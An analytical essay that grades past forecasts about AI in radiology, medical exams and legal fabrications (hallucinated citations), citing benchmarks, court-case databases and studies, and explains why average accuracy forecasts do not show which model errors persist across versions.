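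Image classifiers beat radiologists at some tasks well before 2021. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that in 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most of these models look for one finding in one kind of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Slashdot's summary of the article, also titled *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, adds that the models lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when used at different hospitals. By the first deadline, the forecast had come true for some single findings but not for reading a whole scan.

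AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that the number of practising US radiologists rose by 12% between 2010 and 2025, slightly faster than the population. Pay is a better test of demand than headcount, which is limited by the number of training places. Average pay was $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015 before adjusting for inflation, and vacancy rates were at a record high, so employers evidently wanted more radiologists than they could find.

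One reason is that radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images. Another is that caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Even if AI had taken over all the interpreting in those years, and the rest of the work had grown with caseloads, hospitals would still have needed 80% (0.64 × 1.25) of the radiologists they started with. The US public insurers Medicare and Medicaid also pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, so better software alone could not have removed the need for a doctor.

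In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That fits what he said about deep learning doing better, but his advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if image analysis is most of the job. A radiology residency often lasts five or six years, so a country that stopped training people in 2016 would have had almost no new radiologists after about 2022. A doctor in training wrote in The New Republic that they knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

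Hinton now expects a radiologist and AI together to interpret most medical images. He gave no date this time.

### The medical licensing exam

Doctors in the United States must pass a three-part licensing exam, the USMLE. In December 2022, the same month Bommarito and Katz forecast that a model would pass the bar exam, Kung et al. (2022) reported that ChatGPT scored at or near the pass mark on all three parts without special training. Three months later, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored more than 20 points above the pass mark on official practice materials.

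Hardly anyone seems to have published a dated forecast of either result, perhaps because ChatGPT had more or less passed the medical licensing exam before most people thought to ask whether it could. On the bar exam it still fell short, so forecasters had something left to predict.

The nearest substitute is a question about MMLU, the benchmark from the 2021 tournament, which includes some medical subjects. In *AI competence in diverse fields of expertise*, isinlor (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters when AI would become competent across it, and the question resolved on June 20, 2025. Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020) gives a community median of July 28, 2025, from 86 forecasters. This median is undated and Metaculus forecasts can be revised, so its 38-day error, which would be excellent for a forecast made in 2020, may come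 from one made only months before the question resolved.

One crowd, on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, forecast medical performance directly. The drug company Roche asked it whose model would lead MedHELM, a leaderboard of medical tasks, on September 30, 2025. The crowd's final forecast gave DeepSeek, a Chinese company, an 87% chance. DeepSeek did lead, so that forecast had a Brier score of about 0.02.

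This is less impressive than it looks, because a final forecast may be only days old and forecasters can pick the leader without predicting how good its answers will be. The ranking also depends on which models the leaderboard's maintainers have tested. According to Good Judgment Open, the leader by February 2026 was a version of GPT-5 dated August 7, 2025. That version already existed when DeepSeek ranked first, so the maintainers probably hadn't added it yet.

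### Radiology's Last Exam

Exam questions usually put the relevant facts into words, which makes them much easier for a language model. AuntMinnie's *Optimized ChatGPT Turbo passes radiology board-style exam* reports that a ChatGPT model with a search engine correctly answered 90% of 150 text-only radiology questions. Models did far worse when they had to interpret the scans.

Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues collected 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans for *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), each with one diagnosis that an expert could reach from the image alone. Four radiologists, four trainees and five models each had to name the most specific diagnosis. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct one half a point. In November the team ran a newer model on the same cases with the same prompt and published the result in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees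 on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025).

| Reader | When tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 2025 | 83% |
| Trainees | 2025 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, highest reasoning setting | November 2025 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, web version | November 2025 | 51% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 29% |
| o3 | August 2025 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | August 2025 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 1% |

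The rise from 30% to 57% took a little over three months and equals 1.1 logits, about as large a gain as AI Digest's respondents expected on Cybench in a year.

The claim that Gemini outscored the trainees is less certain. The first paper also breaks the scores down by type of scan, with the trainees getting 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. Those figures average 56%, so they and the overall score of 45% can't both be right. The models' breakdowns match their overall scores, while the radiologists' is off by about four points. If the trainees scored 56%, Gemini's web version did worse than they did and its best setting matched them. The comparison would be weak evidence in any case, because it included only four trainees.

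In the first paper, Datta and colleagues also came close to forecasting how long a weakness would last. They read the models' written reasoning and found that the models often missed abnormalities that radiologists could plainly see. They suggested that this problem "may not be addressed solely through increased model scale or reasoning capabilities". They had some evidence for this, since raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high made it take six times as long but improved its score only from 25% to 26%.

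Two months later they wrote that progress was faster than many of them had expected. In one case of appendicitis, GPT-5 had failed to find the appendix and diagnosed a different bowel disorder, while Gemini 3.0 Pro located the appendix, described the inflammation and ruled out similar conditions. Anyone who had taken the first paper as a reason to expect years of low scores was soon proved wrong.

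The suggestion itself is harder to grade because it has no deadline, it is hedged with "may", and Google might have improved Gemini by means other than scale and reasoning. The team also didn't count how many of each model's errors came from overlooking something. Gemini made fewer errors in total, but the scores don't show whether overlooked findings became a smaller share of them.

### Confident mistakes

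In 2026 the same laboratory released a second version with 200 cases and 16 models, described in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Readers now rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earns full points if correct and loses the same number if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero.

For example, suppose a fully confident answer earns 10 points if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong, while declining to answer scores zero. A model that answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 130 right ends with 600 points. A radiologist who answers 140 cases with full confidence, gets 120 right and declines the other 60 ends with 1,000. A hospital would have good reason to prefer the radiologist, even though the model diagnosed more cases correctly.

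The real results look similar. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro was the best model and nearly matched the radiologists. The team thinks several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more cases, especially the models built for medical use, which attempted almost every case.

The ten-year version of Hinton's forecast came close to being true on one measure, diagnosing a single difficult image, though with general-purpose language models rather than the specialised classifiers he had in mind. A forecaster who had predicted this accuracy correctly would still have been badly wrong about whether a model could work unsupervised, because that depends on whether it can identify its doubtful answers.

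### From a diagnosis to a patient

Models do better in studies of written cases. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on diagnostic tasks, including 143 published teaching cases and real cases from an emergency department. The study came out in spring 2026, well over a year after o1, so it probably understates what newer models can do with the same cases.

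It also covers less of a doctor's work than some of the publicity implied. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, objects to the press release's claim that the model outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. The task was to give a second opinion on what the diagnosis might be. Nobody had to act on it, order the next test or manage the patient.

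Peter Attia MD's *Clinical performance of AI models* describes a test that comes nearer to that. The test took 21 models through 29 standard cases step by step, from possible diagnoses to testing and treatment, with the earlier information available at each step. The Decoder reports that an April study of 21 models, apparently this one, found them unready for unsupervised clinical use. The cases were still written, so someone else had already examined the patient and decided what to record.

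None of this shows whether doctors do better with a model's help, because they can ignore good advice or accept bad advice. Some evidence comes from radiology, where *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes an evaluation on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray images. Clinicians made significantly fewer major errors when a product from Aidoc helped draft their reports. But *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (Issue Number One, 2026) reports that new imaging algorithms need so much oversight and validation that they have so far done little to relieve heavy workloads.

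Regular use of AI may also weaken doctors' unaided skills, which a comparison of doctors with and without it on the same day would miss. In a Polish study of colonoscopies, which The Decoder also reports, doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths when working without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had come to use it regularly. The study was observational, so something else could have changed in the same period, and the AI was an image detector rather than a language model. But a fall of about a fifth is large enough to matter to a hospital whose AI system sometimes goes down.

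### How few forecasts there are to score

People have made many predictions about AI in medicine, but very few can be graded. The medical questions on forecasting sites tend to be about something other than the quality of a model's work, or to have distant deadlines. In January 2026, the consensus on RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 3% chance that the US medical regulator would authorise a device with language-model functions by March 31, an outcome that depends on the regulator's pace as much as on the technology. Manifold's *How many ML/AI-powered clinical diagnostic tests will become standard-of-care* lists a market that gave an 83% chance of AI replacing radiologists as the main reporters of US scans, without human oversight, before 2050, a forecast that may not be gradable for decades.

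The record is thin, but forecasts about whether a model will answer correctly have done best. Those that proved wrong after 2022, such as the doubts about radiology images, were mostly too cautious. Forecasts that the job would shrink have done worst. Forecasts that doctors would do better with AI have almost no record, because even Hinton's revised forecast has no deadline, and the clinical studies measured the effect without a published prediction to compare it with.

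Forecasts are lacking even though suitable tests exist. Datta and colleagues kept their 50 cases private so that models couldn't train on them, and ran the same cases again when a new model came out. The best score on those cases a year later would be a very clear target for a forecast, but nobody seems to have predicted a figure.

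## The forecast that fabricated citations and facts would disappear by 2025

Hardly anyone published a dated forecast of how good AI's medical answers would be, but there were several about fabrications, the false statements and invented sources that language models present as real (commonly called hallucinations). In 2023 some prominent people in AI said fabrications would be mostly gone within two years, while others said they would never go away. Law is a good field for checking these forecasts because a cited case either exists or doesn't, and judges often write about invented ones.

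### The forecasts of 2023

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, wrote on X that fabrications would be "largely eliminated by 2025". According to Crovitz's *AI gets accurate*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied, "Bet?", and Gary Marcus, a scientist who often criticises claims about AI, said he had already offered Suleyman a $25,000 bet and heard nothing back. Marcus later added that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as a model that still gets things wrong 20% of the time. Crovitz describes only a proposed bet, with no agreed terms.

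The same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience in New Delhi that OpenAI would get the problem "to a much, much better place". He thought this would take "a year and a half, two years", and that "at that point we won't still talk about these". That put his estimate between December 2024 and June 2025.

*Tech experts are starting to doubt…* (O'Brien, 2023) quoted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, alongside Altman. "This isn't fixable," she said. Bender argued that a language model only strings together likely words, so any correct result "is by chance". She acknowledged that companies could tune models to be right more often, but expected the remaining errors to be more obscure and harder for readers to notice.

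Other forecasts were bolder. In The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), Marcus recalls that LinkedIn's founder, Reid Hoffman, offered in 2023 to bet any amount that fabrications would be gone in three months, then declined when Marcus proposed $100,000. According to Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (2024), a former Google researcher said in April 2024 that fabrications would be solvable within a year. "Solvable" is weaker than "solved", because a company could know how to fix a problem without having fixed it.

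### What would count as fixed

Bender's remark prompted a play-money market on Manifold, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* Traders put the chance at 33% at one early point, 5% by June 2025 and 8% that November.

Much of the discussion was about what "fixed" meant. The market's creator first said the answer would be no if the creator could reproduce a fabrication by copying someone's prompt. A trader objected that this was a very high bar, because people would still be able to find such prompts long after models almost never failed in ordinary use. The creator then suggested that a reduction of 95% or more would be enough. Someone else asked whether the reduction would be measured against GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or the previous model.

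Refusals further complicate the forecast, because a model can avoid fabricating by declining to answer. One trader compared a system that is right 80% of the time, wrong 0.1% of the time and otherwise answers "I don't know" with one that is right 99% of the time and wrong 1%. The trader preferred the first, but another thought it would answer only trivial questions.

The answer at the end of 2025 was plainly no by the creator's original standard, so the November price has a Brier score of about 0.006 and the early 33% has a score of about 0.11. A second market, Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, was at 40% in February 2026. Its creator has settled one dispute by saying that the whole product counts, including web search, not just the language model.

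### The Stanford test of legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. By early 2024 both sold AI tools that search a legal database and give the model the documents they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) at Stanford and Yale tested three of these tools on 202 questions, which they registered publicly beforehand to avoid suspicion that they had chosen questions the tools got wrong. The set had 80 general research questions, 70 whose answers depended on the place or date, 22 that contained a false premise and 30 about simple facts. The team ran them between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. A grader who hadn't seen the original grades agreed with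 85% of them on a sample of 48.

An answer counted as a fabrication if it contained anything incorrect or cited a source that didn't support it. For example, an answer saying the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage would count if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning. Refusals and answers that cited nothing for their main claims counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Fabricated | Fabricated, as a share of complete answers |
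|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |

(The last column is calculated from the others, which are rounded.)

These are not rates of invented cases. Of the ten Westlaw errors that Magesh and colleagues explain in detail, nine misdescribe real court decisions, often by stating the opposite of what the court held, and one invents a paragraph of the bankruptcy rules. When the team asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who doesn't exist, it described a real case decided by a different judge. The link worked, so the citation was "hallucination-free" by LexisNexis's definition. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that the researcher Charlotin has since reviewed legal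 vendors' marketing and found that most had overclaimed and later backtracked.

If Marcus reported Suleyman's 20% correctly, two of the three tools had already met it in spring 2024 counting all questions, but none had counting only complete answers. With 202 questions, the 17% has a margin of error of about five points, so even the result for all questions isn't certain.

Longer answers are also more likely to contain at least one error. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, which probably explains some of the difference between their error rates of 33% and 17%.

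### Newer measurements

People still cite the 17% to 33% range as if it were current. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) attributes it to a 2025 article, but the tests in that article date from spring 2024. Nobody seems to have run the same 202 questions on newer versions of the tools, so there is no comparable figure for the end of 2025.

The nearest thing to a test of this forecast is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025), which compared ChatGPT, three specialist products and a group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. The four AI products scored within four points of each other, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi, one of the vendors, reports 80% accuracy for its own product, compared with 71% for the lawyers.

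Alexi's 20% of inaccurate answers can't be compared with Lexis+ AI's 17% from the year before, because the questions differed and Vals AI didn't include the products Magesh and colleagues had tested. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* mentions their absence in its headline. Vals AI also scored citations separately, so a correct answer with a bad citation could count as accurate there and as a fabrication in the Stanford study. The lawyers' 71% is still useful because it provides a human comparison, which the Stanford study lacked, and shows that requiring AI to make no mistakes would hold it to a higher standard than these lawyers met.

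*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) measures the share of legal citations that a model invents, which is closer to what people feared in 2023. The share was around 25% for GPT-3.5, fell to 1.23% for early GPT-4o models from mid-2024, and rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. GPT-4o's result is better than it looks, because GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, while GPT-4o cited more obscure ones.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that the problem isn't fading with newer models. The rate didn't fall consistently, but it was about 95% lower for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5, and about 74% lower for GPT-5.1. If the Manifold creator's 95% threshold had applied to legal citations, with GPT-3.5 as the baseline, the problem would have counted as fixed in summer 2024 but no longer by the end of 2025.

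A rate per citation also looks much smaller than a rate per document. If a model invents each citation with probability *q*, independently of the others, a brief with *n* citations contains at least one invented case with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

A brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one fabricated citation at GPT-4o's rate, and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also put more citations in each document, which raises the chance further.

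Error rates also vary with the kind of source cited. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), graders found that models got 66.9% of their references to past cases wrong but only 14.8% of their references to statutes. A single figure for "legal fabrications" would depend heavily on how many of each the test included.

The measured fabrication rate can even depend on which list of real sources is used to check the citations. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) reports results from checking the same text against two copies of one national legal registry, built ten weeks apart. The fabrication rate was 15% to 21% with the first copy and 0.1% to 1.1% with the second. Someone who saw only these results could have concluded that fabrications had nearly disappeared in ten weeks, even though the models' answers hadn't changed.

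### Charlotin's database of court decisions

Most news reports about fabrications in law rely on a count of court decisions. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began collecting these decisions in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

The database had 116 cases on May 25, 2025, as Willison noted at the time. By late December it had about 712, about 90% of them decided that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The count was 1,545 by June 4, 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and 2,184 by October 10, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company. Robert gives 2,334 as of November 23.

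Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He says the database doesn't track the larger number of fake citations in court filings. The number of cases it contains, *N*, can be written as

$$N = U \times r \times m \times d$$

*U* is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, and *r* is the share of those filings in which the AI fabricates something. *m* is the share of fabrications that people fail to catch before filing, and *d* is the share of those uncaught fabrications that a judge writes about and Charlotin finds. The 2023 forecasts were mainly about *r*. Nobody knows any of these four values, so *N* could have risen even if *r* fell.

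The other numbers probably changed. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Hicks adds that people without lawyers use the same tools, often because they can't get a lawyer. These people are probably worse at catching a fake case, and they account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries in Vaquill's count, compared with 587 that involve lawyers. The database rarely shows which model was responsible. Of those 587 entries, 466 list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

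After two New York lawyers filed a brief full of cases ChatGPT had made up, the first well-known incident of its kind, Willison hoped in 2023 that the publicity would stop other lawyers from repeating the mistake. He later called this naive. Lee (2026), a barrister, recalls in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that in February 2025, when he knew of two or three British cases, he thought better technology would soon make the problem insignificant. He now lists 100 confirmed or suspected cases and says he was wrong. His count shows that the problem is still significant, but not that the technology failed to improve.

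The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, which is plausible because use has been growing.

The counts for the latest quarters are still incomplete, though. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the November total leaves 944 from earlier years, over 200 more than the database had in late December 2025, so Charlotin must have found those later. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 also grew by about a third, it would reach 500 and the decline could disappear. The actual increase will probably be smaller, because the database was less than a year old in December 2025 and had a larger backlog of cases to add.

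### How errors can rise while the error rate falls

Suppose people ask AI one million legal questions in a year and 5% of the answers, or 50,000, contain a fabrication. A few years later the rate has fallen to 0.5%, but people ask 20 million questions, so 100,000 answers contain one. The total has doubled even though the rate is ten times lower. The rate would have had to fall to 0.25% to keep the total at 50,000.

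Neither number is enough to measure harm, which could range from a few minutes of a lawyer's time, if the lawyer catches the fabrication, to the loss of a client's case if nobody does. Among US entries involving lawyers where the database gave an amount, Vaquill found a median penalty or fee award of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. Those figures leave out the time that judges and opposing lawyers spend looking for cases that don't exist.

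Researchers can count total errors better in science, because they can check references directly without waiting for someone to complain. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found a sharp rise in nonexistent references after language models became widely used. Its conservative estimate was 146,932 nonexistent references in 2025 alone.

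### Grading the forecasts

| Forecast | Rate per answer | Total harm | Complete absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman: "largely eliminated by 2025" | Arguably right if 20% errors are allowed, otherwise wrong | Wrong | Wrong, though he didn't predict it |
| Altman: "much, much better" within two years | Right | Wrong | Wrong, though he didn't predict it |
| Bender: "This isn't fixable" | Wrong if it means little improvement, which she didn't say | Right so far | Right so far |

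(The middle column relies on counts of errors and court cases, since nobody has measured total harm.)

Suleyman's forecast fails on any ordinary meaning of "largely eliminated". GPT-5.1 invented about one legal citation in 15, and a lawyer couldn't safely file a brief without checking every one. The 20% threshold is more favorable to him, but it comes from Marcus. GPT-3.5 was already fairly close to that threshold on invented citations, at around 25%. Reaching it on answers to legal questions would have been a big improvement, because Magesh and colleagues cite earlier work in which general-purpose models fabricated 58% to 82% of the time. In *Agents of action*, Suleyman later predicted only that AI would be "way smarter and more accurate" in 2025, which is too vague to score.

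Altman was right that the rate of fabrication would fall a lot. About a year after he spoke, well before his deadline, GPT-4o's legal citations were far more reliable than GPT-3.5's. But "much, much better" has no threshold, so the forecast was easy to get right. His more specific claim, that people would no longer be talking about fabrications, was wrong. Axios published *Why AI is still making things up* on June 4, 2025, almost exactly two years after he spoke.

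Bender was right that fabrications would persist, but her forecast had no deadline, so it can never be confirmed, and a future model could still disprove it. Her claim that correct answers are a matter of chance fits the evidence poorly, because Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly supported answers to 65% of the Stanford questions, which it couldn't have done by luck. Marcus writes in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that GPT-5 "didn't solve hallucinations", which is true but doesn't show how much less often it fabricates than earlier models.

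Bender and Altman could both be right. The mathematician Atsushi Suzuki argues in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that no model can avoid fabrications entirely but that developers can make them extremely rare. For a lawyer's purposes, the problem would be solved if a model invented only one citation in a million.

Bender's other prediction, that the remaining errors would be harder to notice, has received less attention but may prove the most useful. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed in February that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law, according to Calvert (2026) in *A Ceaseless Struggle*. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should therefore check whether a source supports the claim, not just whether it exists.

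Users could have caused the shift as much as models did. Lawyers can check that a case exists in seconds but have to read it to check what it says, so those who do only the quick check will remove the invented cases and leave the misquoted ones. Charlotin records whether each decision involved an invented case, a false quotation or a misrepresented source, so someone could track how the mix has changed. But those records include only errors that a court noticed, and Bender's prediction was about errors that people miss.

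## Why a forecast of average accuracy does not say which errors will last

Bender predicted that the remaining fabrications would be the kind readers find hard to notice. Most other forecasters predicted how often models would be right. Even someone who knew next year's average accuracy exactly couldn't tell from it which of today's errors the next model would still make.

### Luck cancels out in an average

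Suppose a model can answer 80% of a large pool of questions, and someone tests it on 500 of them drawn at random. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error (the typical chance variation) of a score *s* on *n* right-or-wrong questions as

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

For this test it is 1.8 percentage points. The score stays close to 80% because lucky guesses on some questions offset slips on others, so a forecaster can predict the score without knowing which questions the model will get wrong.

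This helps much less with a forecast about one kind of error. Suppose the model overlooks a contract amendment on 2% of the questions. The test should then produce about 100 failures of all kinds, give or take 9, including about 10 overlooked amendments, give or take 3. Chance variation is 9% of the total failures but about 30% of the overlooked amendments. If a newer model overlooked only five amendments on a similar test, the improvement could easily be luck.

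Lucky and unlucky answers cancel out this well only when the questions are independent. Many tests ask several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark. The formula also leaves out the forecaster's mistakes about progress. The 2025 survey's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems, missed by 7 points. That is about four standard errors, so bad luck in the test explains little of the miss.

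Real gains and losses cancel in an average too. To separate real changes from noise, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two versions of Meta's Llama, ten times each. The newer version's average was 1.6 points higher. It was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, and it did worse in physics but better in law, psychology and economics. Between two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, the average rose by 2.8 points but law got worse. The Qwen losses are less certain because, in one of Cacioli's checks, chance alone could have produced as many. These are small models, but a lawyer who upgraded to the newer Qwen because of its higher average could have got worse answers.

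### How many old errors survive

Suppose one model fails 200 of 1,000 tasks and its successor fails 100. Anywhere from none to all of the successor's 100 failures could be on tasks the older model also failed. If the two models' errors were independent, the successor would fail 10% of the older model's 200 failed tasks, or 20.

| Old errors that survive | Old errors fixed | New errors |
|---|---|---|
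| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 20 (independent errors) | 180 | 80 |
| 50 | 150 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 90% in every row. In general, if the two models' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of tasks that both get wrong must satisfy

$$\max(0,\; p_1 + p_2 - 1) \;\le\; \text{shared errors} \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2)$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies these limits to two models that judge the same claims. If one model is wrong on 10% of the claims and the other on 5%, both can be wrong on anywhere from 0% to 5% of them. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.5%.

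The last column of the table counts tasks that the older model got right and the newer one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which studied image classifiers, calls these negative flips. *MUSCLE* (2024) also found them in updates to language models, and found more when the overall gain was small.

A newer model can miss many questions that an older one answered correctly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 on 3,000 hard multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points, yet the newer model missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that the older one had answered correctly. These figures imply that it fixed about 430 old errors, and that about 1,330 of its 1,690 errors were on questions the older model had also missed. If the two models' errors had been independent, they would have shared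 only about 990. On easier mathematics problems, the newer model missed only 31 of the 1,196 that the older one had answered correctly.

Sheng and Lu tested small open-weight models, but new versions of commercial models also make errors that older versions did not. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models grade how relevant search results were. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched human graders more often than version 3.1, but wrongly graded 5.7% of the results that version 3.1 had graded correctly. On one set of results, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini lowered the match with human graders from 56% to 36% with one prompt and raised it from 39% to 45% with another.

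Two models usually share more errors than they would if their errors were independent, because some tasks are hard for every model and some have ambiguous answers. *FinGREAT* (Mehra, Routledge and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 models on classifying 483 passages from company accounts. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each got 35 wrong, and 27 of those passages were the same. If their errors had been independent, about two or three would have been. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both missed a four-option question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them.

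If the two models' errors in the table overlapped as strongly as Fable's and Astra's, relative to the possible range, about 80 of the successor's 100 errors would be ones the earlier model also made. That is a better first guess than 20, but it is still uncertain because Fable and Astra are rivals rather than successive versions. We also can't tell from it which 80 errors would remain.

Some errors also seem to disappear when the models have not changed. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of biomedical research questions, selected 423 questions that three models had all failed. When the same models tried again five days later, there were 77 questions on which at least one model no longer failed. Someone who had tested a new model instead of rerunning the old ones might have credited it with fixing all 77.

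### Twice the errors in one percentage point

If a forecaster predicts 99% accuracy and the model reaches 98%, the forecast missed by one percentage point, an excellent result by the standards of the 2025 survey. But the model makes twice as many errors as predicted. A firm that runs 10,000 documents through it and planned to correct 100 mistakes will have to correct 200.

This is a substantial miss on the logit scale. The logits of 98% and 99% differ by 0.7, and the same difference would take a model from 50% to 67%. The same error about the pace of progress therefore produces a miss of 17 points around 50% and one point around 98%.

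The forecast for a single kind of error can be even further off without affecting average accuracy much. If overlooked amendments were forecast to fall to 0.1% of documents but fell only to 0.5%, overall accuracy would be just 0.4 points lower than expected, but there would be five times as many overlooked amendments. Benchmarks can't easily detect a difference that small, because in some of them, such as SWE-bench Verified, more than 0.4% of the questions are probably faulty.

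### What a clean test rules out

A model that makes no errors of some kind in 1,000 trials may still make them. The highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean test of *n* trials is the *p* that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

A failure rate of about 3/*n* would produce no failures in *n* trials only 5% of the time. For 1,000 trials, that rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the classic warning that seeing no events doesn't show the risk is zero.

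Setting a lower limit on how often a model could be making errors takes many more tests. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that about 2,995 cases without an error are needed to bound an error rate at 0.1%. A limit of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000. Error-free tests also do little to distinguish between models. A model that fails once in 2,000 uses has a 61% chance of passing 1,000 trials without a failure, and one that fails four times as often still has a 14% chance.

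All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 1,000 trials are ten questions about each of 100 contracts, and the model gets either all ten right or all ten wrong for each contract, only 100 trials are independent and the limit rises to about 3%.

Independence matters even more when a firm has a second model check the first. Suppose each has passed 1,000 trials. If their failures are independent, multiplying the two limits of 0.3% suggests that at most nine errors in a million would get past both. If both models fail on the same cases, the limit is still 3,000 in a million. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that when failures may depend on each other in any way, testing the parts separately gives no better guarantee than testing the whole system. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that real models do fail together. When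 models got a Colombian legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### Long tasks and recovery from mistakes

Small errors in forecasting a model's accuracy per step can become large errors when a task has many steps. If a task has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the tasks. At 99.9% per step, it completes 90%. A forecast that is off by less than one point on per-step accuracy can be off by more than 50 points on task completion.

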